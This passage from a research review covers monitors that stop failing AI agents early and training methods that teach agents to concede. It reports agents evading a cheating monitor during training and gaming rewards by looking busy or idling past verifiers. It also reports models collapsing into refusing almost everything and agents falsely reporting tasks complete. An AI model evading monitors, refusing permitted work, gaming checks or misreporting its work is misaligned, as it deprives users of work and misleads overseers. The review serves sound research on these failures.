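| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% | 0.0% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% | −29.0% |

On Verified, the monitor did little harm because it rarely stopped a run. It stopped nine of the 425 GPT runs, six of which would have failed, and none of the Claude runs. The savings depend on a few expensive runs. In a wider set of 499 GPT runs, three of the eight correct stops produced two-thirds of the savings from correct stops.

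On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and 30 that would have failed. About 43 percent of the runs it stopped were failures, compared with 32 percent of all runs, so its selection was only a little better than chance. The cost per success still fell, because the total cost fell by about 45 percent and the number of successes by 28 percent. Stopping expensive runs can lower the cost per success even when the monitor is poor at detecting failure.

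The false-stop rate there was 27.8 percent, against a target of 5 percent. An unlucky sample of 90 runs can't explain this, since a true rate above 10 percent would rarely go undetected in a sample that size. Liang and colleagues point out that successful runs are longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, which gives the monitor more chances to stop them. But that adds only one check to a typical run, so the scores of successful runs must also have been higher on Pro. A threshold set on one collection of tasks can therefore fail badly on another, even when the monitor ranks runs about equally well on both, as it did here.

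In one case, the monitor stopped a successful run at step 20, where the agent was repeatedly trying to recover a stuck terminal. In another, it missed a failing run in which the agent's own tests passed and the agent was ready to finish. Failures like the second limit how much any monitor can save, because the agent is about to stop anyway. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on long programming projects, found that in 52 percent of failed stages the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem. Few failures came from running out of time.

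### Why the best predictor lost money

Claude Opus 5 predicted failure better than any other model in the study. Given a stretch of a failing run and a stretch of a successful run at a similar cost, it gave the failing one the higher score about 75 percent of the time on Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 56 percent for StopLoss and 50 percent for guessing. Yet Claude Opus 5 raised the cost per success by 34.7 percent.

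The monitor avoided 16.0 percent of the agent's costs and lost 4.3 percent of successes, which would have been worthwhile if monitoring were free. But its checks cost 44.9 percent as much as the agent's whole work, so the cost per success rose by a factor of (1 − 0.160 + 0.449)/(1 − 0.043), or about 1.35. The result was worse still when GPT-5.6 Sol monitored GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model. The checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 total for the runs.

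A strong monitor makes more sense when the agent's work is expensive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent on Pro, using Claude Opus 5 as the monitor cut the cost per success by 26.5 percent, a little less than StopLoss did. But it kept more of the successes (95.3 percent) and stopped more of the failures (31.1 percent) than StopLoss, so a company that values finished work highly should prefer Opus 5 in this setting.

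All these savings depend on prices. Liang and colleagues charge the full rate for text that a model has read before, but an agent rereads its history at every step, and providers often discount such text. A discount would lower the cost of the agent's work and make monitoring relatively more expensive. The 4.5 percent saving on Verified would disappear if the cost of monitoring relative to the agent's work rose 3.8-fold. The savings on Pro would remain even if it rose tenfold.

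### Six checks and one promise

A monitor that checks a run several times has several chances to stop it wrongly. If each check wrongly stops 2 percent of successful runs, two checks together stop 2 percent when they stop the same runs and 4 percent when they stop different ones. Six such checks could stop as many as 12 percent.

To address this problem, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, added a check after each of the first six rounds, where a round is one action by the agent and the response to it. In each check, a simple classifier uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its action, to estimate whether the run will fail. Each check has its own allowance for false stops. A search tries 46,656 combinations of allowances and picks the one that saves the most computation while keeping the share of successes at least two points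 above the target on a separate set of tasks. The search can therefore allow fewer false stops in rounds where the classifier is unreliable and more where it works well.

The table gives the share of generated tokens saved for three targets. The last column shows the best result from a single check.

| Environment and model | 90% of successes kept | 95% kept | 97% kept | 90% kept, one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
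| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 31.6% | 40.1% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 6.9% | 22.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 29.9% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 26.4% | 8.3% |

In every case, the average share of successful runs kept was within 2.4 percentage points of the target. When Ruan and colleagues gave the same six checks equal allowances, they saved at most 8.3 percent of tokens, so most of the benefit comes from choosing when to be strict.

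With a target of 95 percent on WebShop, classifiers that read Qwen3-1.7B's internal activations saved 41.6 percent of tokens, while classifiers that used only outside signs, such as error messages and output length, saved 9.9 percent. A company that uses a closed model through its provider can't see the activations, so it would have to rely on outside signs.

These conditions are much easier than StopLoss's. The models have at most 7 billion parameters, and the tasks are crafting items from recipes in a text game and buying products in a simulated shop, with no more than 20 rounds. The new tasks also came from the same environment as the ones used to set the thresholds. In a third environment, where Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, the method had too few successes to learn from and saved only 2 to 4 percent, but this failure was safe because it mostly let the runs continue.

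### Why a 99 percent guarantee takes 299 successes

Setting a target for the share of successful runs a monitor keeps does not guarantee that the monitor will meet it. To get a guarantee, Ruan and colleagues freeze the monitor and test it on successful runs that were not used to design it. If the monitor kept only 99 percent of successful runs, the chance that it would keep all *n* runs in the test would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the monitor keeps at least 99 percent of successful runs therefore takes 299 test runs if it stops none of them, and 473 if it stops one.

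| Guaranteed share of successes kept | Successful runs needed, with no false stops |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

Better predictions don't reduce these numbers. An agent that succeeds half the time needs about 600 complete runs to produce 299 successes, which is a small number for AlphaGo Zero but a large one for an agent whose runs take hours. The guarantee also covers only tasks like those in the test, so it would not have prevented StopLoss's threshold from failing when it was moved from one benchmark to another.

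Training the monitor also takes complete runs. If those cost as much as 800 ordinary runs, and the monitor then cuts the cost of each run by 20 percent but adds 2 percent of its own, it breaks even after about 4,400 runs. A company that already has records of its past runs would break even after far fewer.

### Restarting instead of abandoning

A false stop does less damage if the agent gets another try. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a small monitor (0.6 billion parameters) that reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on final results and on how many of the failing tests the agent's unfinished work already fixed. On SWE-bench Verified, with a 5 percent target for false stops, it saved 14.6 to 20.4 percent of tokens across four models. It stopped 23 to 35 percent of failing runs, far more than StopLoss did on the same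 benchmark. But it was trained on runs from that benchmark, while StopLoss was trained on a different collection of tasks.

When the monitor stops a run, a fresh copy of the agent starts the task again without the old conversation. In one version, the copy starts from nothing. In the other, it can inspect the earlier copy's code edits and apply or remove them, and it is told that the edits may be wrong. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the extra tokens in brackets.

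| Model | False-stop target | No monitor | Restart from nothing | Restart with old edits available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 48.2% | 50.8% (+12%) | 52.2% (+37%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 48.2% | 49.8% (+12%) | 52.0% (+39%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 66.6% | 67.2% (+18%) | 69.8% (+30%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 66.6% | 66.8% (+18%) | 71.8% (+44%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 10% | 62.2% | 64.0% (+7%) | 65.2% (+21%) |
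| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 62.2% | 63.6% (+10%) | 65.2% (+37%) |

With the 25 percent target, the monitor stopped 194 of Qwen3.6-27B's 500 runs, and 80 of those would have succeeded. Restarting from nothing lost 22 of the 80 and rescued 23 of the 114 failures, a net gain of one. Offering the old edits lost seven and rescued 33. Its advantage over restarting from nothing was statistically significant for this model and for all three models combined, but not for either of the other two alone.

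Restarting produces more successes but uses more tokens. With the old edits available, each extra success took as many tokens as seven to twelve ordinary runs, so the average number of tokens per success rose. The method suits someone who needs particular tasks done more than someone who wants to use the fewest tokens per success.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for when interrupting an agent raises its success rate. If interruptions spoil a share *d* of the runs that would have succeeded and rescue a share *k* of those that would have failed, the failure rate must be above *d*/(*d* + *k*). For Qwen3.6-27B with the 25 percent target, that threshold is about 10 percent when the old edits are available and 32 percent when they aren't. The agent failed 33 percent of the time, just above the second threshold, which is why restarting without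 the old edits barely helped.

In their own experiments, Vasudev and colleagues undid the agent's last action or added a warning instead of restarting the agent. Their monitor ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94 percent of the time, yet using it on a set of research questions cut one model's success rate from 64 to about 38 percent. Another model's success rate did not fall with the best of the same interventions. They suggest measuring *d* and *k* on 50 tasks before using a monitor, although so few tasks can give only rough estimates.

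### If the agent trains under the monitor

StopLoss and the other monitors described so far watch agents whose training is finished. An agent that keeps learning might find ways to avoid being stopped. The nearest evidence comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, in which Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised a small model whenever a monitor caught it cheating. The model often learned to evade the monitor.

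Even without a monitor, an agent can also learn to look busy. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter coding agent with extra rewards for activity such as editing files and running tests. The agent did more of both, but only about 5 percent of its attempts passed any test. A monitor that treats activity as a sign of progress could create the same incentive, though Verma's experiment doesn't test that.

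Some developers already stop runs early during training to save computation. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cuts off mathematical reasoning that appears to have gone wrong and scores it as a failure. The resulting model reached 46.3 percent on a competition test, compared with 45.3 percent for ordinary training. *Divergent Paths* (2026) includes a setting that lets a quarter of the runs in each group finish regardless of what the monitor predicts, so part of the reward always comes from real results. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) scores unfinished runs and skips the final tests during training. This saves more work, but no test result can then correct an agent that has learned to produce promising beginnings.

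### What the score leaves out

A monitor's score doesn't show why a run is failing. On the invoice task, the score might rise after several access-denied errors and trigger a stop, but it wouldn't show that the service needs a key. A fresh copy of the agent would then run into the same error.

The training labels don't separate infeasible tasks from unlucky attempts either, because every failed run gets the same label. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this label doesn't prove a run couldn't have recovered. *RTPO* (2026) makes a similar point about early failures in training, since no finite number of continuations can show that every possible one would fail.

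*Continue or Restart?* (2026) distinguishes between recognising hard tasks and telling good attempts at a task from bad ones. A monitor that only recognises hard tasks is no better than a filter that rejects them before work begins, and it wastes the work the agent does before the first check. It is also a poor guide to restarting, because the task will be just as hard on a new attempt.

Wang and colleagues trained their monitor on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at the same stage, hoping it would learn to tell them apart. With a 15 percent target for false stops, it caught 58.1 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's failures. It still caught 44.9 percent without the recent steps, when it had little information beyond the task description and the length of the run. The agent's actions therefore add useful information, but much of what the monitor detects may be the difficulty of the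 task.

The agent can often explain why a run is failing, as it could on most of the blocked tasks that Chen and colleagues set. If a monitor just ends the run, the agent can't report the obstacle.

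## How can training teach an agent to concede without teaching it to quit early?

An agent that stops by itself can report the obstacle. The obvious way to teach it to stop is to reward it for conceding. The reward has to be high enough to make conceding a hopeless task worthwhile, but low enough that the agent still attempts hard ones. Designers can calculate a suitable range, but even with a reward in that range, an agent may never learn the behaviour the reward favours, or it may learn to concede everything.

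### The threshold that a reward creates

Suppose an agent has an answer ready and must either submit it or concede. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and conceding earns *a*. If the answer is right with chance *p*, submitting it earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. That is more than *a* when

*p* > (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ).

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and conceding earns nothing, the agent should submit when its chance of being right is above 0.5. If conceding earns 0.5 instead, the threshold rises to 0.75.

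Rewarding concessions and penalizing wrong answers both raise the threshold, so a designer who does both should calculate the combined effect. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for a right answer, a concession and a wrong answer give the same threshold as rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Training with GRPO has the same effect with either set, because GRPO scores each attempt only relative to the others in its group. If the designer switches from one set to the other, the reward for a timeout has to shift too, or it may end up above the reward for conceding.

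### How a payment shortens the run

An agent that can keep working has to decide how many attempts to make. In the earlier example, the task has a 0.6 chance of being feasible and each attempt carries a penalty of 0.05. The agent should stop once the reward for conceding exceeds the Gittins index, the reward at which continuing and stopping are equally good. The index starts at 0.72 and falls with every failure.

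| Payment for conceding | When the agent should stop | Tasks completed | Conceded tasks that were feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.17 | after the sixth failure | 53% | 15% |
| 0.17 to 0.37 | after the fifth | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 to 0.51 | after the fourth | 46% | 26% |
| 0.51 to 0.61 | after the third | 39% | 34% |
| 0.61 to 0.67 | after the second | 31% | 42% |
| 0.67 to 0.72 | after the first | 18% | 51% |
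| above 0.72 | before the first attempt | 0% | 60% |

A reward of 0.1 for conceding doesn't change when the agent should stop, but it does make conceding better than stalling until time runs out. A reward of 0.5 moves the stopping point from the sixth failure to the fourth. Above that, small increases sharply reduce the share of tasks completed, from 46 percent at 0.50 to zero at 0.73.

The same reward for conceding also affects tasks differently. With a reward of 0.2, the agent forgoes one attempt on the task in the table. On a harder task, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the index is below 0.17 from the start, so the agent should concede without trying.

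### Why a model that never concedes can't learn from the reward

Training can reward a behaviour only if the model sometimes shows it. If none of a model's attempts ends in a concession, the reward for conceding has no effect on training, whether it is 0.1 or 0.9.

Concessions can be extremely rare. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models of the time ordinary benchmark questions with permission to answer "I don't know". They told the models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and a right answer would earn 1. The models typically said they didn't know on less than 1 percent of the questions and got more than 10 percent wrong.

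*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance on number puzzles and introduced a training method, CaRL (Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning), to address it. The training included about 144,000 attempts. A model that concedes once in 10,000 attempts would concede only about 14 times during that training, sometimes on puzzles it could have solved.

CaRL creates concessions from failed attempts. Whenever an attempt ends in a wrong answer, the software copies the reasoning up to the final answer and adds a sentence admitting that the model can't solve the problem. The model then writes a short summary of how far it got. A right answer scores 1, the rewritten copy scores 0 and the original wrong answer scores −1. All of them go into the same GRPO group.

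Each score depends on the group's average, so this doesn't simply teach the model to concede. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a puzzle are right. Rewriting copies of the 12 wrong answers adds 12 concessions, and the average over all 28 is −0.29, so training makes conceding more likely. If 12 of the 16 are right, only 4 concessions are added. The average over all 20 is then 0.4, and training makes conceding less likely. The switch happens when half the attempts are right, which matches the threshold of 0.5. A puzzle with no correct attempts also becomes useful for training.

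### What CaRL achieved

Guan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested the models on new Countdown puzzles and on Sudoku, which was not in the training. The table shows how many puzzles each model solved and, when it didn't solve one, how often it gave a wrong answer instead of conceding.

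| Model and training | Countdown solved | Wrong answers among unsolved | Sudoku solved | Wrong answers among unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 59.7% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 89.4% |
| 8B, ordinary reward | 64.1% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| 8B, three-valued reward alone | 62.7% | 99.0% | 44.6% | 86.0% |
| 8B, fine-tuning on examples | 59.1% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| 8B, CaRL | 61.0% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |
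| 14B, before training | 63.3% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 80.5% |
| 14B, three-valued reward alone | 68.2% | 23.0% | 48.4% | 79.0% |
| 14B, fine-tuning on examples | 63.1% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 14B, CaRL | 67.3% | 1.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

The three-valued reward worked fairly well by itself on the larger model, but the smaller model trained with it gave wrong answers in 99 percent of unsolved cases. Rewarding the smaller model with 0.5 for conceding, which raises the threshold to 0.75, only reduced that to 98 percent. This fits the idea that concessions were too rare for the reward to matter. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the smaller model conceded 13.9 percent of the Countdown puzzles before any of this training, so concessions may have been scarce in training rather than absent.

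Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions and suitable refusals looked almost as good as CaRL on Countdown. On Sudoku, however, the 8B model solved almost half of the puzzles before fine-tuning, but afterward it refused about 95 percent and solved none. It gave few wrong answers only because it refused most of the puzzles. A team that tested such a model only on familiar tasks would miss this problem.

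CaRL also lowered accuracy compared with the ordinary reward, by 3 percentage points for the smaller model on Countdown puzzles and by about 6 points for the larger model on Sudoku. On two general tests of mathematics and science, accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.5 points, and answers became 16 and 25 percent shorter.

The method seems better at teaching a model to admit failure than to stop early. On the hardest Countdown puzzles, CaRL's answers averaged 6,156 tokens, only 13 percent fewer than with the three-valued reward alone. This makes sense because the rewritten examples keep all of the failed reasoning and change only the ending. A tool-using agent would have used most of its resources before conceding.

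One of the published examples also shows why the wording of a concession matters. The trained model gave up on making 151 from eight numbers and reported that it had found no valid expression. That was true, but a solution existed, so claiming that the task was impossible would have misled the user.

### A higher penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues got good results from the reward alone with a method called Reinforced Hesitation. They gave a reward of zero for conceding and trained several copies of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The tasks were logic puzzles about islanders who each either always lie or always tell the truth.

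| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Right when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99% |
| 20 | 95% | it conceded every puzzle |

With a penalty of 1, the model conceded about 60 percent of the hard puzzles and 10 percent of the easy ones. This small model may have learned from the reward alone because its instructions required it to say "I don't know" if it lacked confidence. That could have produced enough concessions for training to reinforce, although Mohamadi and colleagues didn't compare training with and without the instruction.

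The model trained with a penalty of 20 conceded every puzzle, which earns 0, even though a better policy was available. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 using the penalty of 20, it still averaged 0.559 per puzzle.

Early training probably explains this. At first, about 40 percent of answers were longer than the limit, and each of these received 1.5 times the penalty. With a penalty of 20, those answers alone would lower the average reward by 12, so conceding was by far the quickest way to raise the reward. The model with a penalty of 10 almost got stuck in the same way. It conceded on about 90 percent of the puzzles around step 80, then settled at about 40 percent.

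### Collapse into refusal

A small reward for refusing can cause the same collapse in agents that use tools. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Right answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. With no reward for refusing, the model learned to answer 49 percent of the questions correctly. With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9 percent of them and answered none correctly.

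The threshold formula can't explain this, since a model that is right half the time should answer even if the reward for refusing is 0.05. But a model that hasn't yet learned to search may be right less than 5 percent of the time, and would then get more reward by refusing. GRPO can also magnify a small reward. If seven attempts out of eight are wrong and one is a refusal rewarded with 0.05, GRPO gives the refusal the same score it would give a single correct answer. Until correct answers appear, a reward of 0.05 therefore pushes the model towards refusing as strongly as a reward of 1 would.

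Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 worked examples of searches before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. A fixed reward for refusing to answer then led to fewer wrong answers, but also many fewer correct ones. Zhang, Fan and colleagues therefore propose varying the reward by question. They measure how often the model got each question right before it learned to refuse, and give a larger reward for refusing the ones it usually got wrong.

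If the earlier success rate is *p*, the base reward for refusing is 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, the model should attempt questions it gets right more than half the time, and lowering γ to 0.2 reduces that threshold to about a quarter. The reward also falls when the model refuses more often than expected and rises when it refuses less often.

| Starting point | Payment for refusing | Correct overall | Refused | Correct when it answered |
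|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | none | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| No worked examples | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| No worked examples | set per question | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Worked examples first | none | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Worked examples first | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Worked examples first | set per question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

When training started with worked examples, setting the reward for refusing separately for each question worked better on both counts than a fixed reward of 0.2. But the per-question reward relies on an old measurement of the model's ability. Even with γ at 0.2, the model gets about 0.45 for refusing a question it almost never got right. This strongly discourages it from practising the questions it has most to learn from, so a trainer would need to repeat the measurement as the model improves.

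Adding unanswerable questions to the training data is simpler, but it didn't work reliably. When these questions made up 30 percent of the data, the model that hadn't been trained on worked examples refused 52 percent of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47 to 31 percent. The model that had been trained on worked examples refused only 1.8 percent. It had almost never refused before, so the reward had little to reinforce.

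### Learning what should trigger a stop

An agent can also learn to stop at about the right rate for the wrong reason. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that decides when a simulated doctor has asked a patient enough questions to make a diagnosis. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had said.

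The method Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination trains a model on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, the last answer raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percent, so the model should stop. In the other, a different last question leaves that chance below 30 percent, so it should continue. Both conversations are equally long, so the model can't use length to tell them apart. A stronger model also writes an explanation of each decision for the training data.

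Training on the pairs made the model's stops coincide with the answers that mattered. In a direct test on such pairs, the original model chose correctly 57 percent of the time. Training on pairs without explanations raised this to 85 percent, while training on pairs with explanations raised it only to 66 percent. Explanations may still help with unfamiliar cases, because a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations scored 77 percent with explanations and 65 percent without, though that comparison used only about 30 test conversations.

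CaRT teaches a model to stop when it knows enough, but a similar method could teach an agent to concede when a task is hopeless. A trainer could pair a run in which the agent reads "access denied" with an equally long run in which the same command works. An agent trained on such pairs would have to decide whether to quit based on the message rather than the number of steps.

### Setting the threshold after training

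A team can avoid rewarding concessions by training a predictor of success and later applying a threshold to its forecasts. In a separate paper also called *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse a rule that stops a model's reasoning when its expected reward falls below the value assigned to conceding. They prove that with perfect forecasts this rule is never worse than finishing every answer, and is better whenever it has some chance of stopping.

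The forecasts come from a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input. One model answered 16 percent of a set of olympiad mathematics problems correctly. When the rule made it concede nine problems in ten, it answered 64 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 34 percent for the other methods. A user can change the reward for conceding at any time without retraining the model, which isn't possible when the threshold is part of the training reward.

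The rule can make an agent that uses tools concede too soon, though. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of success, conceding earns 0.4, and the next command will reveal whether its chance is really 60 percent or zero, with both results equally likely. Running the command doesn't reduce the reward. Under the rule, the agent concedes immediately because 0.3 is less than 0.4. If it runs the command first, it will continue half the time and concede half the time, which earns an average of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that waiting can have value. Their strongest result, that no other way of conceding does better, assumes that the model already writes the best possible answers, and it concerns text generation rather than tools with uncertain results.

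### The agent that does nothing

Any reward for conceding also has to exclude agents that never try. The benchmark τ-bench tests how agents handle customer requests under a company's rules. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the agent should refuse them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent.

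The empty agent passed because the verifier compared the airline's database with the correct final state. A proper refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does doing nothing. If developers used this verifier as a training reward, an agent with a success rate below 38 percent could improve its score by giving up on every task.

Later versions only partly fixed the flaw. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the airline tasks that keeps 26 of the original 50. The page lists wrong answer keys, unclear requests and dates in the past among the reasons for removing tasks, but doesn't mention tasks that an idle agent can pass. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited 146 airline and banking tasks in the successor, τ²-bench, and found that an agent that did nothing still got full marks on 23 of the airline tasks.

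A team can test for this problem with little effort before training starts by running an agent that does nothing on every task and checking that the verifier fails it. In the audit by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, the idle agent failed all 72 tasks they could check from two benchmarks of command-line and scientific work, so the flaw isn't universal. The test matters more when a model writes the verifier. On the command-line tasks, verifiers written with seven standard coding agents rejected the idle agent only 64 to 94 percent of the time, counting a missing verdict as a failure to reject. The figure for the researchers' own system was 97 percent.

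An idle agent can also produce something that looks like work. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a data-collection benchmark that scored the format of the results and the accompanying log. An empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. Similarly, a polite, well-organised explanation alone shouldn't earn the reward for conceding. CaRL's reward can be earned this way, because it identifies a concession by its wording and doesn't check the summary that follows.

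### Solvable twins and true obstacles

A developer can pair each infeasible task with a solvable one, as *AgentAbstain* does in its tests, so that idling brings the agent no net reward. The two tasks should look as similar as possible, for the same reason as CaRT's pairs.

However, twins can distort the agent's expectations. Suppose half the training tasks are infeasible, and an "access denied" message is ten times as common on those tasks as on feasible ones. An agent that sees the message should then put the chance that the task is infeasible at 91 percent. If only one task in 20 is infeasible in ordinary use, the chance given the same message is 34 percent. An agent that learned its expectations from the twins would concede far too readily. The trainer can correct this by adding ordinary feasible tasks until the mixture is realistic.

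A stricter rule rewards the agent for conceding only if it names the true obstacle. An idle agent gets no reward, because it has to investigate before it can name an obstacle such as a missing key. The rule works when the developer created the obstacle and so knows what it is. It is less useful when a task is too hard for the agent, because there is no single obstacle to name. Agents might also learn to guess common obstacles, so the trainer should vary the obstacles and penalise wrong explanations.

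The reward must also depend on whether the model itself conceded. Chen and colleagues tried a version of their agent's software that detected blocked tasks and filed concessions automatically. A check based only on whether a concession was filed gave credit on 53 of 64 tasks, although the model wrote none of those concessions.

### Proofs and second attempts

For some tasks, the agent can prove that no solution exists. A puzzle that uses four numbers once each has at most 7,680 arrangements of numbers, operations and brackets, so an agent that can run code can try them all. The proof would earn the reward regardless of the agent's reputation for giving up. But eight numbers have about 280 billion arrangements, and searching them all requires a cleverer method. In the invoice example, the agent can show that the key isn't anywhere it is allowed to look, but it can't show that nobody has one.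 None of the training experiments described here required a proof.

When proof is impossible, a trainer can use the random check from the contract models, continuing some conceded runs and lowering the reward for those that succeed. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, conceding earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0. The trainer continues one conceded run in ten and subtracts 5 if it succeeds. If *p* is the chance of success, conceding then earns 0.5 − 0.5*p* on average, so it beats an attempt only when *p* is below one in three. Without the check, the threshold is one in two. Conceding a hopeless task still earns the full 0.5. Continuing every conceded run and subtracting 0.5 for each success gives the same threshold and a steadier signal, but takes ten times as many continuations.

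Even ten failed continuations are weak evidence that a task was hopeless. If each has a 5 percent chance of success, all ten will fail about 60 percent of the time.

Mohamadi and colleagues did something similar after training by asking their model the same puzzle again each time it conceded. With up to 64 tries per puzzle, accuracy rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent for the model trained with a penalty of 1, and the share of puzzles it conceded fell from 19.5 to 0.5 percent. About four in five of the new answers were right, so the model could solve most of the puzzles it had conceded, though conceding might have been reasonable with only one try. A trainer who checks concessions this way should decide in advance how many more attempts the agent would really get.

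Asking the agent to reconsider takes fewer resources. Chen and colleagues had an agent judge whether retail tasks were feasible, then challenged its judgments once in neutral terms. The agent corrected 58 percent of its wrong judgments and abandoned only 2.5 percent of its right ones. But the challenge also made it concede 3.5 percent of the feasible tasks that it had judged correctly.

### Tests on longer tasks

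Most of this evidence comes from puzzles and questions that a model answers without tools. CaRT's medical conversations had at most 20 questions, and the agents that Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained only searched and answered. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trained agents that use a wider range of tools and included unsolvable tasks, but its reward gave no credit for conceding them. An unfinished run could still score up to 0.3 for taking some of the required actions.

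Chen and colleagues came closest to testing twins and true obstacles on long tasks. They used command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and retail customer service tasks from τ²-bench. An automated search changed the model's prompts, control flow and stopping rules over eight rounds, without training the model itself, and kept the version with the best score.

When the search rewarded only correct concessions, the agent's score on blocked command-line tasks rose from 45.3 to 93.8 percent. These same tasks guided the search, so the score doesn't measure how well the agent would do on others. When the agent was tested on new shop tasks, its score on blocked ones stayed at 25 percent, and its success on feasible ones fell from 59.4 to 28.1 percent.

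A separate search also rewarded the agent for completing feasible tasks. The agent improved less on the blocked command-line tasks, from 53.1 to 76.6 percent, but its success on feasible ones rose from 55.8 to 72.1 percent. On the new shop tasks, it completed 59.4 percent of the feasible ones and conceded none of them. It handled 10 of the 32 blocked tasks correctly, compared with 8 for the agent from the other search. With one run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

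Obstacles that appear only during the work, like the missing key in the invoice example, remained the hardest. Eleven of the new shop tasks had such obstacles, and neither search produced an agent that properly conceded any of them. None of these studies trained a model's weights with a reward for conceding on tasks that take hours, so it is still unknown whether CaRL's rewritten failures or a reward set for each task would help there.

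## How can an agent be made to report failure honestly?

An agent can stop at the right moment and still give a false account of what happened. On the invoice task, it might correctly decide after two access-denied errors that more attempts are pointless, but then tell the user that the test now passes. Nobody will then look for the missing key. Honest reporting therefore needs measurements and rewards separate from those for stopping.

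### How often agents claim too much

Suppose an agent completes two-thirds of its tasks and reports success every time. Its "done" is right 67 percent of the time, so the report adds nothing to what the user already knew. If the agent admits four out of five of its failures, "done" is right 91 percent of the time, even though the agent completes no more tasks than before.

Few studies count false completions directly. The clearest figure is still from *Multi-step SWE*, where agents reported about half of their failed stages as complete.

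Office work has the same problem. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a customer asking an AI travel agent for a quiet hotel room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. Someone grading only the conversation might pass the run, and the customer would discover the failure at check-in.

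ThinkingBox instead grades the records the agent leaves behind. Each task starts from a known set of records, and a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the software compares the records with what they should contain, so the agent can take any steps that leave them correct. In 30 of the 507 tasks, a judge also answers narrow questions about the final message, such as whether the agent told the customer that a room preference wasn't guaranteed.

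In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5 percent of runs, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on only 47.5 percent of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89 percent of the tasks and every time on only 11 percent. So a user who saw an agent process a refund correctly yesterday can't assume it did so today, and needs an accurate report of each run.

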